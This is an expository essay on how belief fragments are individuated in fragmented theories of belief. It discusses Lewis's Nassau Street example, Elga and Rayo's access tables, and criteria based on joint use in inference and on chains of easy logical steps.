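# What makes two beliefs part of the same fragment

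## Belief fragments and the question of where one ends

Theories of fragmented belief hold that the information in a person's mind is divided into parts, called belief fragments, and that each fragment can guide thought and action separately from the rest. Such a theory needs an account of where one fragment ends and the next begins. The individuation problem is the question of what makes two pieces of information belong to the same fragment rather than to different ones.

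The standard example comes from David Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). Sara Aronowitz (2023), reviewing *The Fragmented Mind*, a collection of papers on the subject, observed that the example appears in almost every chapter. Lewis, a philosopher at Princeton, used to think that Nassau Street in that town ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. Even so, the three beliefs are inconsistent, because a street within 20 degrees of east-west and a railroad within 20 degrees of north-south differ in direction by at least 50 degrees.

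In classical logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, yet Lewis did not believe everything, or even the conjunction of the three claims. He explained that his beliefs had broken into fragments, which came into action in different situations and never all at once. The street belief belonged to one fragment, the railroad belief to another, and the parallel belief to both. Each fragment was consistent, and because he did not reason from a mixture of the two, he never arrived at the contradiction. When the fragments came together, his beliefs changed immediately, and he concluded that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

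Lewis described his beliefs but said little about how he acted on them. Andy Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021) adds some examples of behavior. When asked which way is north, Egan's Lewis points across the street if he is walking along Nassau Street, and along the tracks if he is on the train. In both places he says that the street and the tracks run parallel, and he walks at right angles to them to get from one to the other. No single map of a possible town explains all this behavior. A single impossible map doesn't explain it either, because someone using one might give up or pick directions at random, and Lewis does neither. Two ordinary maps do explain it. On the street he uses a map on which the street and tracks both run east-west, and on the train he uses one on which both run north-south.

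Robert Stalnaker stated the idea in general form in *Inquiry* (1984), in a passage that *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* quotes in full. One belief state may explain how a person tends to act in some contexts, or in some kinds of action, while another explains how he tends to act in others. He can be "in two stable belief states" at the same time, without switching between them, each a standing disposition that shows only in its own kind of situation. On the train, Lewis still had his street map in the sense that he would have used it if he had got off and walked to Nassau Street. Two fragments can also guide different kinds of action at the same time. In a case Egan adapts from Stalnaker, Ron plays expert chess while giving his classmates sincere and terrible advice about their own games.

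Philosophers use fragments to explain why people hold inconsistent beliefs, why they fail to draw conclusions from what they believe, and why they can recall a fact in answer to one question and not another. Egan illustrates failed inference with someone whose television goes off in a power cut and who then goes upstairs to check email on a computer that needs the same power. His example for recall is Lucille, who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but agrees at once when asked whether it was Gretl.

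In a 2026 blog post, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says such models are a promising way to account for failures of logic, but he calls the picture of information stored in separate fragments "still a crude simplification".

### The individuation problem

An individuation criterion completes the sentence "two pieces of information that an agent has stored at a given time belong to a common fragment if and only if ...". The completion must not mention fragments, or the criterion would be circular. It should also cover every pair, including pairs with no subject matter in common. Egan, borrowing a phrase from Dirk Kindermann, calls this "the vexed question of how to individuate fragments", and lists questions, tasks, physical locations and incoming stimuli as some of the things a theorist might appeal to.

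Philosophers often posit fragments because a person's beliefs contradict each other, but contradiction can't settle which beliefs share a fragment. Aaron Norby's *Against fragmentation* describes a man called Magellan who believes that Apple Street runs north-south, that Banana Street runs east-west, and that the two are parallel. Magellan sometimes acts on both of his beliefs about compass directions, and at other times on the belief that the streets are parallel. If he has fragments, then, the two direction beliefs are in one and the parallel belief is in another. In Lewis's case, the two direction beliefs were in different fragments, though the logical relations among the three beliefs were the same. Consistency requires only that no fragment contain all three beliefs. Four ways of dividing them into separate groups meet that requirement, and there are more if groups can share a member,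 as Lewis allowed. Some further fact about the person must determine which grouping is correct. Lewis left open whether that fact concerned how he stored the beliefs or how he used them.

"Belief" here means only stored information that guides output. Bendaña and Mandelbaum offer a similar option in *The Fragmentation of Belief* (2021). Readers who reserve "belief" for states that a person reflectively endorses can substitute "information", and the question of how a mind organizes its stored information remains. We can therefore pose the individuation problem for a neural network without first deciding whether the network has beliefs in a fuller sense.

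The term "individuation" covers several questions, and answering one does not necessarily answer the others. The most basic question is which beliefs belong to the same fragment at a given time.

The same behavior can be described with different numbers of fragments. Lewis counted two, with the parallel belief in both. Someone else could describe the same man as having three fragments with nothing in common, one for the street, one for the railroad and one for their being parallel, and add that the last is active whenever either of the others is. Bendaña and Mandelbaum face a related difficulty when they compare a mind that has two databases, and can open only one at a time, with a mind that has one database and can reach only half of it. They see no important difference between the two, because they distinguish databases partly by the patterns of access they allow. They also say they have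 no idea how to find out whether a given lapse comes from poor organization or from a poor search. According to Aronowitz, theorists disagree about whether there is a fact about how many fragments a person has. Those who take fragments to be real structures in the mind think there is, while those who ascribe fragments to make sense of behavior leave the number to whoever is doing the ascribing.

A fragment can also change over time. If Lewis notices on Nassau Street that a bookshop has moved, it is natural to say that his street fragment is still the same fragment but now contains more. Egan argues that fragmented models must allow new evidence to reach some fragments and not others. Otherwise the fragments would grow more and more alike, and it would be mysterious how anyone came to have several. But this assumes that a fragment can remain the same fragment while its contents change. A rule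 that sorts Lewis's beliefs into groups on Monday and again on Tuesday does not determine which of Tuesday's groups continues which of Monday's. It is even harder to decide what happened when his street and railroad fragments became one. The street fragment may have absorbed the railroad fragment, or both may have ended and a new one begun.

Finally, a mind might store one belief twice. Bendaña and Mandelbaum hold that different fragments can contain separate tokens, or instances, of the same belief, and that the mind can process these tokens independently. On this view, Lewis may have had two stored beliefs that Nassau Street and the railroad were parallel, one for each map. Suppose a passer-by on Nassau Street convinced him that they were not parallel. He would still accept the correction after boarding the train if both maps drew on one stored belief, but if each map had its own, he might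 go on thinking as before once he was on the train.

### Partitions and overlapping covers

A partition of a set puts every item in exactly one group. An overlapping cover puts every item in at least one group, so its groups may share members. Norby sorts Magellan's three beliefs into a partition, while Lewis's beliefs form an overlapping cover.

A criterion partitions beliefs into fragments if and only if the relation "is in the same fragment as" is an equivalence relation, meaning that it is reflexive, symmetric and transitive.

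The same-fragment relation must be reflexive, so that every belief is in the same fragment as itself. Some criteria fail this requirement. Suppose two beliefs are in the same fragment when they guide behavior on the same occasion. Then a belief about a back street that Lewis never walked down, mentioned or thought of again is not in the same fragment as any belief, including itself, because it never guides his behavior.

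The relation of being in the same fragment must be symmetric. If the street belief is in the same fragment as the parallel belief, then the parallel belief is in the same fragment as the street belief. A criterion based on whether one thought calls up another could violate this, since the sight of Nassau Street might remind Lewis of the railroad even if the railroad never reminded him of the street. Norby notes that links in associative networks, a common model of memory, can be asymmetric.

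The relation must also be transitive. If the street belief shares a fragment with the parallel belief, and the parallel belief shares one with the railroad belief, then the street belief must share one with the railroad belief. Lewis's own description fails this condition, so it isn't a partition. The street and railroad beliefs each share a fragment with the parallel belief but not with each other. Requiring transitivity would put all three in a single fragment, which would then contain the contradiction again.

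These properties are enough to put each item in exactly one group. If we group each item with everything it goes with, reflexivity ensures that every item is in at least one group. If two groups shared an item, symmetry and transitivity would connect every member of one with every member of the other, so they would be the same group.

A theorist who wants a partition and also wants to keep Lewis's explanation can count belief tokens instead of types. If Lewis stored one token of the parallel belief with his street belief and another with his railroad belief, the four tokens divide neatly into two groups, even though the three types do not. This works only if Lewis had two tokens of the parallel belief, and wanting a partition is not evidence that he did.

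If fragments can overlap, a list of which pairs of beliefs share a fragment no longer determines what the fragments are. Imagine a Princeton resident who sometimes uses the street belief with the parallel belief, sometimes the railroad belief with the parallel belief, and sometimes the street belief with the railroad belief, but never all three together. Every pair shares a fragment. The same is true of a neighbor who has all three beliefs in a single, inconsistent fragment. A rule based only on pairs can't distinguish these two people, so anyone who allows overlap needs a rule for whole groups of beliefs.

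### What a good criterion would have to do

A criterion is determinate if, once the facts are fixed, it settles which items go together. A division is non-arbitrary if it does not depend on a choice the theorist could equally well have made differently. These two requirements are independent.

Lewis's "roughly" shows that a rule can meet the demand for determinacy and still be arbitrary. If the limit is 20 degrees, any two lines on a map either are roughly parallel or are not, but nothing about streets makes 20 degrees a better limit than 19 or 25. A criterion for fragments could have the same defect. Suppose it put two beliefs in the same fragment when Lewis brought both to mind on at least 70 percent of the occasions that called for either. Given a complete record of his thoughts, the rule would determine whether any two of his beliefs shared a fragment. But a theorist who preferred 60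 percent would get different fragments from the same record and would not be mistaken.

For the reverse case, suppose that most of Lewis's beliefs about Princeton formed two dense clusters, one he drew on around Nassau Street and one he drew on around the railroad, and that any reasonable way of studying him would find the same two. A criterion that followed these clusters would not be arbitrary. But it might still not settle where his belief that the station café closed at six belongs, if he used that belief about equally with both clusters and not very readily with either.

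Egan warns that if theorists can divide situations as finely as they like, they can fit some set of fragments to any behavior, and the fragments then explain nothing. In *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, Michael Murez writes that fragments threaten to be "either explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted". The same dilemma applies to the "mental files" in which some philosophers think people keep information about particular objects, and Murez sets out to answer it.

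There are four criteria for when two pieces of information belong to the same fragment. The first is shared access conditions, where the agent can draw on both under the same elicitation conditions, meaning the same kinds of question, task or situation. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo 2019) makes this idea precise with access tables, which pair each condition with the information available in it. The second is joint use, where the agent can combine the two to reach a conclusion that neither gives alone. The third is common storage or format, where the mind keeps both in the same store, as in Bendaña and Mandelbaum's architecture of independently accessible data structures, or encodes both in the same way, for example as sentences, images or motor routines. The fourth is co-activation, where both guide behavior on the same occasions. Norby objects that talk of fragments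 in this sense merely redescribes the behavior.

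## Shared access conditions

The access criterion groups pieces of information by the conditions under which an agent can draw on them. Differences in access are one of the main reasons for positing fragments, so they are an obvious place to look for the boundaries between fragments.

Elga and Rayo introduce the idea with phone books. In the early 1980s, before anyone could search for phone numbers online, computer hackers prized reverse phone books, which listed entries by number instead of name. A hacker who wanted to trick whoever answered at 545-3899 into revealing something could look up the number and use the person's name to gain their trust. An ordinary phone book contained the same information, but finding the name meant reading through hundreds of pages. The two books differed only in which questions a reader could answer quickly. Elga and Rayo use "accessible" to mean immediately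 available, and they count false information as information.

### Access tables

Human memory also works like this. Jack rarely sees his neighbor Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he answers at once that she is the person in 23-H, but if someone asks for the name of the person in 23-H, he can't recall it. He could redirect a letter addressed to Beatrice Ogden, but he couldn't greet her by name through her door.

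Elga and Rayo record this pattern in an access table, with one row for each elicitation condition, or choice situation that the agent might face. Jack's table, cut down to the two rows that matter, looks like this:

| Elicitation condition | Information available |
|---|---|
| Someone gives Jack a name and asks for the apartment number | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
| Someone gives Jack an apartment number and asks for the name | Nothing relevant |

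To predict what Jack will do, one finds the row for his present situation and assumes that he will try to satisfy his desires given the information in that row. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) makes this more precise by putting a probability function in each row. In condition *c*, the agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility according to the probability function for *c*. A perfectly coherent agent's table has only one row, and the rule is then the same as in standard decision theory.

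Their next example is the puzzle of whether any English word ends in the letters MT. Many people who know how to spell "dreamt" find this hard. Yet if someone had told them beforehand that "dreamt" ends in MT, they might have thought they already knew that. According to Elga and Rayo, solving the puzzle makes old information available for a new purpose. In the later paper, they compare two people looking at a row of blanks followed by MT. Both can use "dreamt" in an essay, but only one can fill in the blanks. The table for the person who is stuck has two rows for the puzzle, one for when the word "dreamt" is salient to her and one for when it isn't.

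Tables can also represent people whose information conflicts. Suppose a witness to a crime confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of lineups, but just as confidently helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless man. An access table has one row for what she recognizes and another for what she helps to draw. This distinguishes her from a second witness who picks out beardless men and helps to draw bearded ones. Saying that she believes both that the culprit had a beard and that he didn't would not distinguish them, because the same is true of the second witness. Nor is she unsure about the beard, since she never hesitates. A condition can thus include the kind of response that the situation calls for, so a table can also represent a patient who can post a card through a slot but can't report the slot's angle.

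Elga and Rayo argue that we could not describe these people without mentioning conditions. Imagine one exam that asks Jack for Beatrice Ogden's apartment number and another that asks him for the name of the person in 23-H. He passes one and fails the other, though he should pass both if he simply believes that Ogden lives in 23-H, and fail both if he doesn't. We can't avoid conditions by saying that he has no belief on the matter until a question prompts him to form one, because something in his mind must already explain why one question prompts the belief so easily and the other does not. If the explanation is that he has a memory, we still have to specify conditions by saying which questions allow him to recall it.

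This is a good argument for the access criterion, because if any adequate description of a person's information has to mention conditions, a theory of fragments can use the same conditions without assuming anything more about the mind. The criterion also avoids circularity, since it doesn't mention fragments, and it applies to any two pieces of information, however unrelated their subjects. It can also explain why Lewis's beliefs are grouped differently from Magellan's, because Lewis's two direction beliefs were available in different places, while Magellan's are available on the same occasions.

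### Rows and profiles

There are two ways to identify the fragments in an access table. One is to treat each row as a fragment, so that a fragment is everything available in a given condition. The other is to treat all pieces of information with the same access profile as a fragment, where a piece's access profile is the set of all conditions in which it is available.

If *R(c)* is the set of items available in condition *c*, the profile of an item *i* is

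*K(i)* = {*c* : *i* is in *R(c)*}.

If fragments are rows, items *i* and *j* share a fragment when *K(i)* and *K(j)* have at least one condition in common. These fragments form an overlapping cover, since the same item can be in many rows. If fragments are classes of items with the same profile, *i* and *j* share a fragment when *K(i)* = *K(j)*. Having the same profile is an equivalence relation, so these fragments form a partition. Norby uses the second definition when he writes that beliefs are in different fragments if the person uses them under different circumstances.

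Two people could agree about everything in Lewis's table and still disagree about how many fragments he had. The table has one row for Nassau Street and one for the train, so if fragments are rows, he had the two overlapping fragments that he described. If fragments are classes of items with the same profile, he had three, and none of them overlap. Each of his three beliefs has a different profile, because the parallel belief is available in both places and each of the others in only one.

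Neither reading is obviously better. If fragments are rows, two items share a fragment whenever there is at least one condition in which both are available, even if Jack can use one of them almost anywhere and the other only when he is standing in his kitchen. If fragments are classes of items with the same profile, two items belong to different fragments whenever there is at least one condition, however rare, in which only one of them is available. On this reading, solving the "dreamt" puzzle would also move the fact about the word's spelling into a different fragment, although the solver has neither learned nor forgotten anything about how to spell it.

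Information that the agent can never use appears in no row, so on the row reading it isn't in any fragment. On the profile reading, all such information has the same empty profile, so a forgotten phone number would be in the same fragment as a forgotten recipe. Since a fragment is supposed to be able to guide thought and action, it seems best to leave such information out of fragments.

### Four facts about a neighbor

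How many fragments there are also depends on which conditions the theorist includes. As an illustration, which is not from Elga and Rayo, suppose Jack knows that (a) Ogden lives in 23-H, (b) Ogden plays the cello, (c) burglars once broke into 23-H, and (d) 23-H has a balcony. If he hears Ogden's name, (a) and (b) are available to him. If he hears the apartment number, (c) and (d) are. Each line of the table below shows how the four facts group by profile under a different set of conditions.

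| Conditions in Jack's table | Groups of facts with the same profile | Number of fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing her name (a, b); hearing the apartment number (c, d) | {a, b}, {c, d} | 2 |
| The same, and hearing a cello (b) | {a}, {b}, {c, d} | 3 |
| The same, and looking up at the facade (d) | {a}, {b}, {c}, {d} | 4 |
| Only "any question about the neighbor" (a, b, c, d) | {a, b, c, d} | 1 |

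On the last line, a fact counts as available if any of the four cues would bring it to mind. Nothing about Jack changes between lines. He has the same memories and would respond to each cue in the same way.

Adding a condition can split a group of items that share a profile, but it can't join two groups, because items that already differ in some condition will still differ. Merging conditions, so that an item counts as available in the merged condition if it was available in any of the originals, can join groups but can't split them. A theorist can therefore move from one fragment towards as many fragments as there are items by using more and finer conditions. With *n* conditions there are 2ⁿ possible profiles, so 20 conditions would be enough to give each of a million memories its own profile.

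Counting rows instead of profiles doesn't solve the problem. The four versions of the table have two, three, four and one rows. A theorist might ignore any row contained in another, and then the cello and the facade would make no difference, because {b} is part of {a, b} and {d} is part of {c, d}. But if Jack heard a cello from a balcony overhead, both b and d might come to mind, and {b, d} isn't part of either original row.

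The grouping also depends on what counts as a piece of information. Elga and Rayo require only that Jack can produce an item quickly, whether or not he stored it in advance. They borrow a comparison from Rohit Parikh, in which someone who orders a book may care only that it arrives soon, not whether the seller had it in a warehouse or printed it on demand. On the approach they prefer, each row describes a whole state of opinion about how the world might be. A state that gives a high probability to Ogden living in 23-H gives at least as high a probability to the claim that either she lives there or burglars once broke into the apartment.

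This either-or claim is therefore available both when Jack hears the name, because a is available, and when he hears the apartment number, because c is. Its profile differs from those of a and c, so there are three groups even with only two cues. To get back to two groups, the theorist would have to sort only the information Jack has stored, and would need some way to find out what that is.

### How finely to divide the conditions

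Elga and Rayo think that access tables can explain a person's behavior by showing that it follows a pattern, and that a table with too many narrow conditions would merely list things the person is disposed to do. They therefore require the conditions to be fine enough to account for as many of the person's rational dispositions as possible, and coarse enough for the table to be a reasonably systematic description of those dispositions. A theorist should look for "a good balance" between these requirements.

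These requirements do exclude some tables. If Jack's only condition were "any question about the neighbor", one would wrongly predict that he could name the person in 23-H. At the other extreme, a table might have separate rows for hearing Ogden's name from a man, from a woman, on a Monday and on a Tuesday. If the same information were available in all of these rows, they could be merged without loss.

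That suggests a theorist could avoid choosing conditions by putting every possible condition in the table, however narrow, and then merging rows that contain exactly the same information. The result would not depend on the theorist's preferences, provided there was a definite fact about which conditions were possible. But it would hardly ever put two memories in the same fragment. Norby points out that two memories generally have different sets of cues, even if some cues elicit both. Someone may be unable to name the capital of Oregon until they see the letters "Sal", and those letters won't help them recall most of the other things they know about Oregon. With every cue in the table, almost every memory would have its own profile. On the row reading, there would be an enormous number of overlapping fragments, one for nearly every cue.

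So a useful table has to leave out some real differences in access, and the theorist has to decide which ones. In Jack's case, a two-row table and a four-row table both seem reasonable. The two-row table is simpler and describes him almost accurately, while the four-row table also covers the cello and the facade and is still short. Elga and Rayo's requirements don't obviously favor either one.

One could try to make "a good balance" exact by giving each table a score. Take the four cues and four facts in the illustration. There are 16 combinations of a cue and a fact, and in each the fact is either available or not. Charge a table one point for every combination it gets wrong and *p* points for every row. If a row covers several cues, count a fact as available in it when any of those cues yields the fact, as before. The best tables of each size then score as follows:

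| Rows | Mistakes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Name, apartment, cello and facade separate | 0 | 4*p* |
| Name; cello; apartment merged with facade | 1 | 1 + 3*p* |
| Name merged with cello; apartment merged with facade | 2 | 2 + 2*p* |
| All four merged | 10 | 10 + *p* |

The rule selects the division into fragments with the lowest score. If the penalty *p* for each row is less than one point, Jack has four fragments. If it is between one and eight points, he has two, and above eight he has one. Once *p* is fixed, the rule gives a single answer unless there is a tie, and the range from one to eight is wide enough that one might take the two-fragment answer seriously. But the rule gives no reason to choose any particular value of *p*.

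The result also depends on how often each cue counts. At three points a row, the two-row table wins with a score of 8 when each kind of cue counts once. Now suppose we count every occasion, and Jack hears the cello on ten evenings but meets each of the other cues only once. Merging the cello with the name then produces ten mistakes instead of one, so the two-row table scores 17 and the table with a separate row for the cello wins with 10. Jack would have three fragments instead of two. Ogden could give him the extra fragment just by practicing more often, even if Jack's memory and his response to every cue stayed the same.

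Minimum description length is a statistical method that avoids choosing a value for *p* by hand. It selects the model that allows the shortest complete description of the data. To apply it to Jack, one would write down the table and a list of the cases the table gets wrong, then measure their combined length in bits. An extra row would be worth including only if it shortened the list of exceptions by more than it lengthened the table.

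This puts rows and mistakes on the same scale, but the length of a description depends on the language. If a language had a single short word for "hearing the neighbor's name or her music", a table that merged the two cues would be shorter in that language than in English. The choice of language usually matters less with a very large body of data, because translating from one general-purpose language into another takes at most a fixed number of extra bits. For a table as small as Jack's, those extra bits could easily exceed the difference in length between the competing tables. A theorist could get a determinate rule by fixing a language and a way of counting occasions, but someone with different conventions could get different fragments without making a mistake about Jack.

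Elga and Rayo do not claim that their requirements pick out a single table. They allow that different theoretical contexts may call for different tables for the same person, and take no position on whether one "super table" could combine them all. In *Fragmentation and information access* they also leave open whether there is an objective fact about which table is correct.

Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience"*, repeats his warning that we can find a set of fragments to fit any behavior. He adds that making an access table fit is even easier if the person's values can also vary between situations, as Elga and Rayo allow. Suppose Jack said nothing when someone asked who lived in 23-H. We could explain his silence by saying that he couldn't recall the name, or that he could but cared more about his neighbor's privacy in that situation. His groaning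 makes the second explanation unlikely, but people often stay silent without groaning. Egan concludes that the theory needs extra constraints and asks what they will be. They matter because, as he explains in his earlier chapter, some possible pattern of behavior should lead us to deny that a person was acting on beliefs at all.

It is also unclear which dispositions a table should account for. In *Idle Questions*, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal describe Juliet, who might be able to tell someone a phone number but not dial it, or might normally remember it but forget it when she is panicking or distracted by loud music. One could add rows for panic and loud music, but it would be odd to conclude that Juliet had a separate fragment for quiet rooms. Kipper and colleagues suggest that beliefs guide action only under certain circumstances, much as a match lights only when there is oxygen, and they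 apply this idea to many cases that they do not regard as fragmentation. If they are right, a difference in access does not always mark a boundary between fragments, and the access criterion has to specify which differences do.

Seth Yalcin and Hoek (2022), in *Questions in Action*, propose indexing beliefs to the questions they answer instead of to elicitation conditions, but questions raise the same problem of how finely to divide them. Hoek notes that if one question covers everything that matters to a choice, any more detailed question does too. When Juliet is in a phone booth and can't finish dialing, Hoek takes her question to be what the last four digits are, but Kipper and colleagues argue that by his own definition it must be what the whole number is.

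### Leaving the architecture open

Elga and Rayo consider another way to settle how fine-grained an access table should be, but decline to require that its structure match the structure of the agent's mind. Under that requirement, if psychologists found that Jack kept his information about people in one store and his information about places in another, that would be a reason to prefer the two-row table. For Elga and Rayo, the rows need not correspond to modules or to any other part of the mind, and an access table leaves open what mechanism makes the information available. They compare this with ordinary decision theory, where saying that someone has a credence of 1/3 that it will rain tomorrow does not usually mean that she has a sentence about rain in her head with the number 1/3 attached to it.

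Because the rows don't have to match internal components, we can compare very different creatures. Elga and Rayo imagine a cantina, like the one in *Star Wars*, where the drinkers belong to many alien species. Two of them might have completely different cognitive architectures, and we might still want to say that both have the same piece of information under the same condition. If the rows had to match internal components, the two drinkers' tables might have no condition in common.

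Elga and Rayo's neutrality also protects them from one of Norby's objections. He argues that fragments would cut across the divisions psychologists have found, because a cue can bring back one memory and not another in the same memory system. A picture of an octopus may remind someone of facts about octopuses but not of facts about spiders, although she keeps both in her memory for animals. This is a problem for anyone who identifies fragments with memory systems. Elga and Rayo don't, so they can give the octopus facts and the spider facts different profiles without saying where she stores them.

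The main drawback is that they give up an independent check on the grain. They can't appeal to how Jack's memory works to choose between two tables that fit his behavior about equally well, so they have to judge which description is more systematic. Neutrality about how memory works also limits what a table can explain. Jack's table shows that he can go from the name to the apartment and not the other way, but it doesn't explain why. Even a complete table would not show whether someone can combine two items available in the same condition to reach a conclusion.

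The limits are clearest when a person learns something new. Suppose a detective tells the witness that the culprit had no beard. She might stop picking bearded men out of lineups, or she might go on as before. Her access table from before the conversation is the same in either case. Egan suggests that fragmented models also specify which kinds of evidence each fragment responds to. This would allow better predictions, but it would also give the theorist another way to group information, since two items might be available under all the same conditions and still respond to different evidence.

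Elga and Rayo call questions about cognitive architecture tremendously important but outside the scope of their project. Bendaña and Mandelbaum regard one such question, how a mind organizes its stored information, as unavoidable.

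## Joint use in inference

The joint-use criterion puts two beliefs in the same fragment when the agent can use them together to reach a conclusion that neither gives alone. Having both available is not enough. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, describes someone who reads an email saying that severe weather has canceled afternoon classes, then walks to the gym and finds it closed for the same reason. He believed that classes were off and that the gym would close if they were, but he didn't combine the two beliefs.

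Lewis's mistake was similar, since from any two of his three beliefs about Princeton he could have worked out that the third was false. Fragmentation can explain why the contradiction did no damage only if he could not freely combine beliefs from different fragments, such as those about the street and the railroad, in inference. The joint-use criterion therefore identifies the boundaries between fragments by the inferences they are supposed to block.

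The criterion also applies to most pairs of beliefs with no subject in common, because someone can always conclude that both are true. It does not apply when one belief entails the other, because whatever follows from the two together then follows from the stronger one alone. It needs an extra rule for those pairs, and for a belief paired with itself.

### Does combine, could at once, could given time

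"Can draw on both" might mean that the agent does combine the beliefs, that she could combine them immediately, or that she could combine them given time.

Suppose two beliefs share a fragment only if the agent has actually combined them in inference. Nearly every belief would then be in a fragment of its own, since few people have ever drawn a conclusion from, for example, their mother's birthday and the boiling point of water. Fragments also couldn't explain why someone fails to combine two beliefs. To say that the man went to the gym because his beliefs were in different fragments would only repeat that he didn't combine them.

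If two beliefs are in the same fragment whenever the person could combine them given time, there are too few fragments. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz describes explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number *ab* is 10*a* + *b*, which is 9*a* + (*a* + *b*), and 9*a* is always divisible by 3. He told her nothing that she didn't already know. Given enough time and help, a child could combine most of what she knows about numbers, so most of it would be in one fragment, including things she has never connected. Stalnaker also thinks of deduction as a process of integrating separate belief states, as Soysal explains in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*. If he is right, someone who combines two beliefs after an hour's thought may have spent the hour merging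 two fragments, so her success doesn't show that the beliefs were in the same fragment to begin with.

The intermediate reading, on which she could combine them at once, fits Lewis's description of himself best. On the street and on the train, he could immediately combine the parallel belief with one of the other two. But did he ever do so? *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* points out that he may never have concluded from the street and parallel beliefs that the railroad didn't run north-south. He was competent to draw the conclusion, but he may not have given it the time or attention. If that is what happened, his three beliefs divide differently on each reading:

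| What the criterion requires | Pairs that qualify | Fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis does combine them | None | 3, with one belief in each |
| He could combine them at once | Street with parallel, railroad with parallel | 2, overlapping |
| He could combine them given time | All three pairs | 1 |

"At once" still needs a limit. On Soysal's account of mathematical knowledge, to know that a mathematical sentence is true, a person must have a procedure that reliably gives the answer within some bound on time, attention and energy, and the bound may vary with the situation. A theorist could likewise say that two beliefs share a fragment if the person can combine them within *t* seconds. Raising *t* can add pairs but never remove any. If every pair of Lewis's beliefs took him either about a second or at least a week to combine, it would hardly matter which limit the theorist chose between those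 times. If the times were spread evenly from a second to a week, every limit would give different fragments, and there would be no reason to prefer one limit to a slightly higher or lower one.

What prompts the person also matters. If a fellow passenger had asked Lewis at what angle the railroad met Nassau Street, he might have seen the problem immediately, because the question would have made him consider the beliefs together. A theorist who says that Lewis couldn't combine them immediately must mean that he couldn't in certain situations, and must then choose those situations, as someone drawing up an access table does.

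### Chains of easy steps

Lewis's case shows that joint use isn't always transitive. An argument by Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, helps to show that transitivity can also fail in ordinary logical reasoning, without contradictory beliefs. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* gives a simplified version, in which an agent can see that a formula s1 entails s2, and that s2 entails s3, but not that s1 entails s3.

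It would be odd for a competent person to fail with only three formulas, but a proof of a hundred lines has the same structure. Each line follows obviously from earlier ones, but nobody can see at a glance that the last follows from the first. If two lines share a fragment exactly when someone can see at once how to get from one to the other, only lines near each other in the proof share one. Requiring this relation to be transitive would put the axioms of arithmetic in the same fragment as every theorem that anyone could reach from them by easy steps.

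Bjerring and Tang use the case against Elga and Rayo, whose access tables have a coherent probability function in each row. Suppose that the agent has access to both easy entailments in the same row. Elga and Rayo treat this as information about how logical words such as "and" work, so there are possible worlds in which it is false. Let *E*₁₂ be the set of worlds in which s1 entails s2, and define *E*₂₃ and *E*₁₃ in the same way. Any world in both *E*₁₂ and *E*₂₃ is also in *E*₁₃, so for any coherent probability function *P*,

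*P*(*E*₁₃) ≥ *P*(*E*₁₂) + *P*(*E*₂₃) − 1.

If the agent is certain of both easy entailments, the right-hand side is 1, so she must be certain of the hard one too. Elga and Rayo's rule for choosing actions then predicts that, if she wants to answer correctly, she will say yes when someone asks whether s1 entails s3, but in fact she has no idea whether it does.

Supposing that she is slightly unsure doesn't help much. If she gives each easy entailment a probability of 0.99, she must give the hard one at least 0.98. But small doubts add up over a long chain, and 50 steps at 0.99 each guarantee only 0.5 for the whole. That might explain why someone hesitates over a long proof, but not why she hesitates if she is sure of every step.

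Bjerring and Tang prove a general result they call local omniscience. On this kind of model, an agent who knows some premises and the necessary rules of inference within one fragment also knows, in that fragment, everything that follows from the premises by those rules. Two premises and the rules for "not" and "if" are enough to produce extremely complicated theorems. So in the model, beliefs in the same fragment combine automatically, however long the inference, whereas people's beliefs do not.

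Elga and Rayo anticipated part of this problem. One of their reasons for using several rows is that a single credence function that respects every obvious entailment must also respect the long ones made up of obvious steps. They require a row to include only the obvious entailments between salient sentences, meaning those in the forefront of the agent's mind. A question about s1 and s2 makes one link available, and a question about s2 and s3 makes the other available, but a question about s1 and s3 need not bring s2 to mind. There may then be no row with both links, and the model no longer predicts that the agent will see the hard entailment.

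This is a reasonable answer to the simplified case, but Bjerring and Tang have two replies. The first concerns sentences built from parts that are already salient. Someone thinking about S1 and S2 can form "S1 and S2", and then "S2, and S1 and S2". The longer sentence contains nothing new, so it is hard to see why it should not be salient too. Their second reply seems to me to affect the model more, because it concerns general rules.

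A first-year logic student learns that whenever "A" and "if A, then B" are true, "B" is true, whatever sentences "A" and "B" stand for. If a row includes this rule and she can recognize instances of it, the row includes every conclusion the rule allows, salient or not. Elga and Rayo could say that she sometimes fails to recognize an instance, but Bjerring and Tang ask what could explain that failure, given that she understands the sentences involved.

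Elga and Rayo also describe how an agent combines information over time. In their example, Moriarty's associate offers Watson a £5 bet that pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson can't see this at first. He attends to one part of it after another, and each time every row of his table gains the logical information that has become obvious. By the end, every row gives the sentence a probability of zero, and he declines the bet. This makes two of the readings of joint use precise. Watson can immediately combine whatever information is in his present row, and given time he can combine whatever a series of shifts in attention would bring together.

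In this simple model, though, he never forgets anything, and every row gains every new piece of information. A student might check the 40 steps of a proof as separate exercises, in random order, over a whole term. According to the model, she would finish the term certain that the last line follows from the first, even if she never realized that the exercises belonged to one proof. Elga and Rayo call the model a toy and say that a more general version would probably not update every row. But to say which rows gain the information, they would already need to know which of her beliefs she can combine, which the criterion was supposed to determine.

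### The missed chess move

A defender of fragments could say instead that whenever someone misses a conclusion, the premises were in different fragments. Soysal calls this ad hoc. A chess player who is trying to win keeps the rules and the position in mind together as she plays. These determine whether she can force checkmate, but she may still miss the move that forces it. Schwarz made the same objection in 2004 in *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)*, adding that if every calculation united two parts of his beliefs, virtually every one of his mathematical beliefs would need its own fragment.

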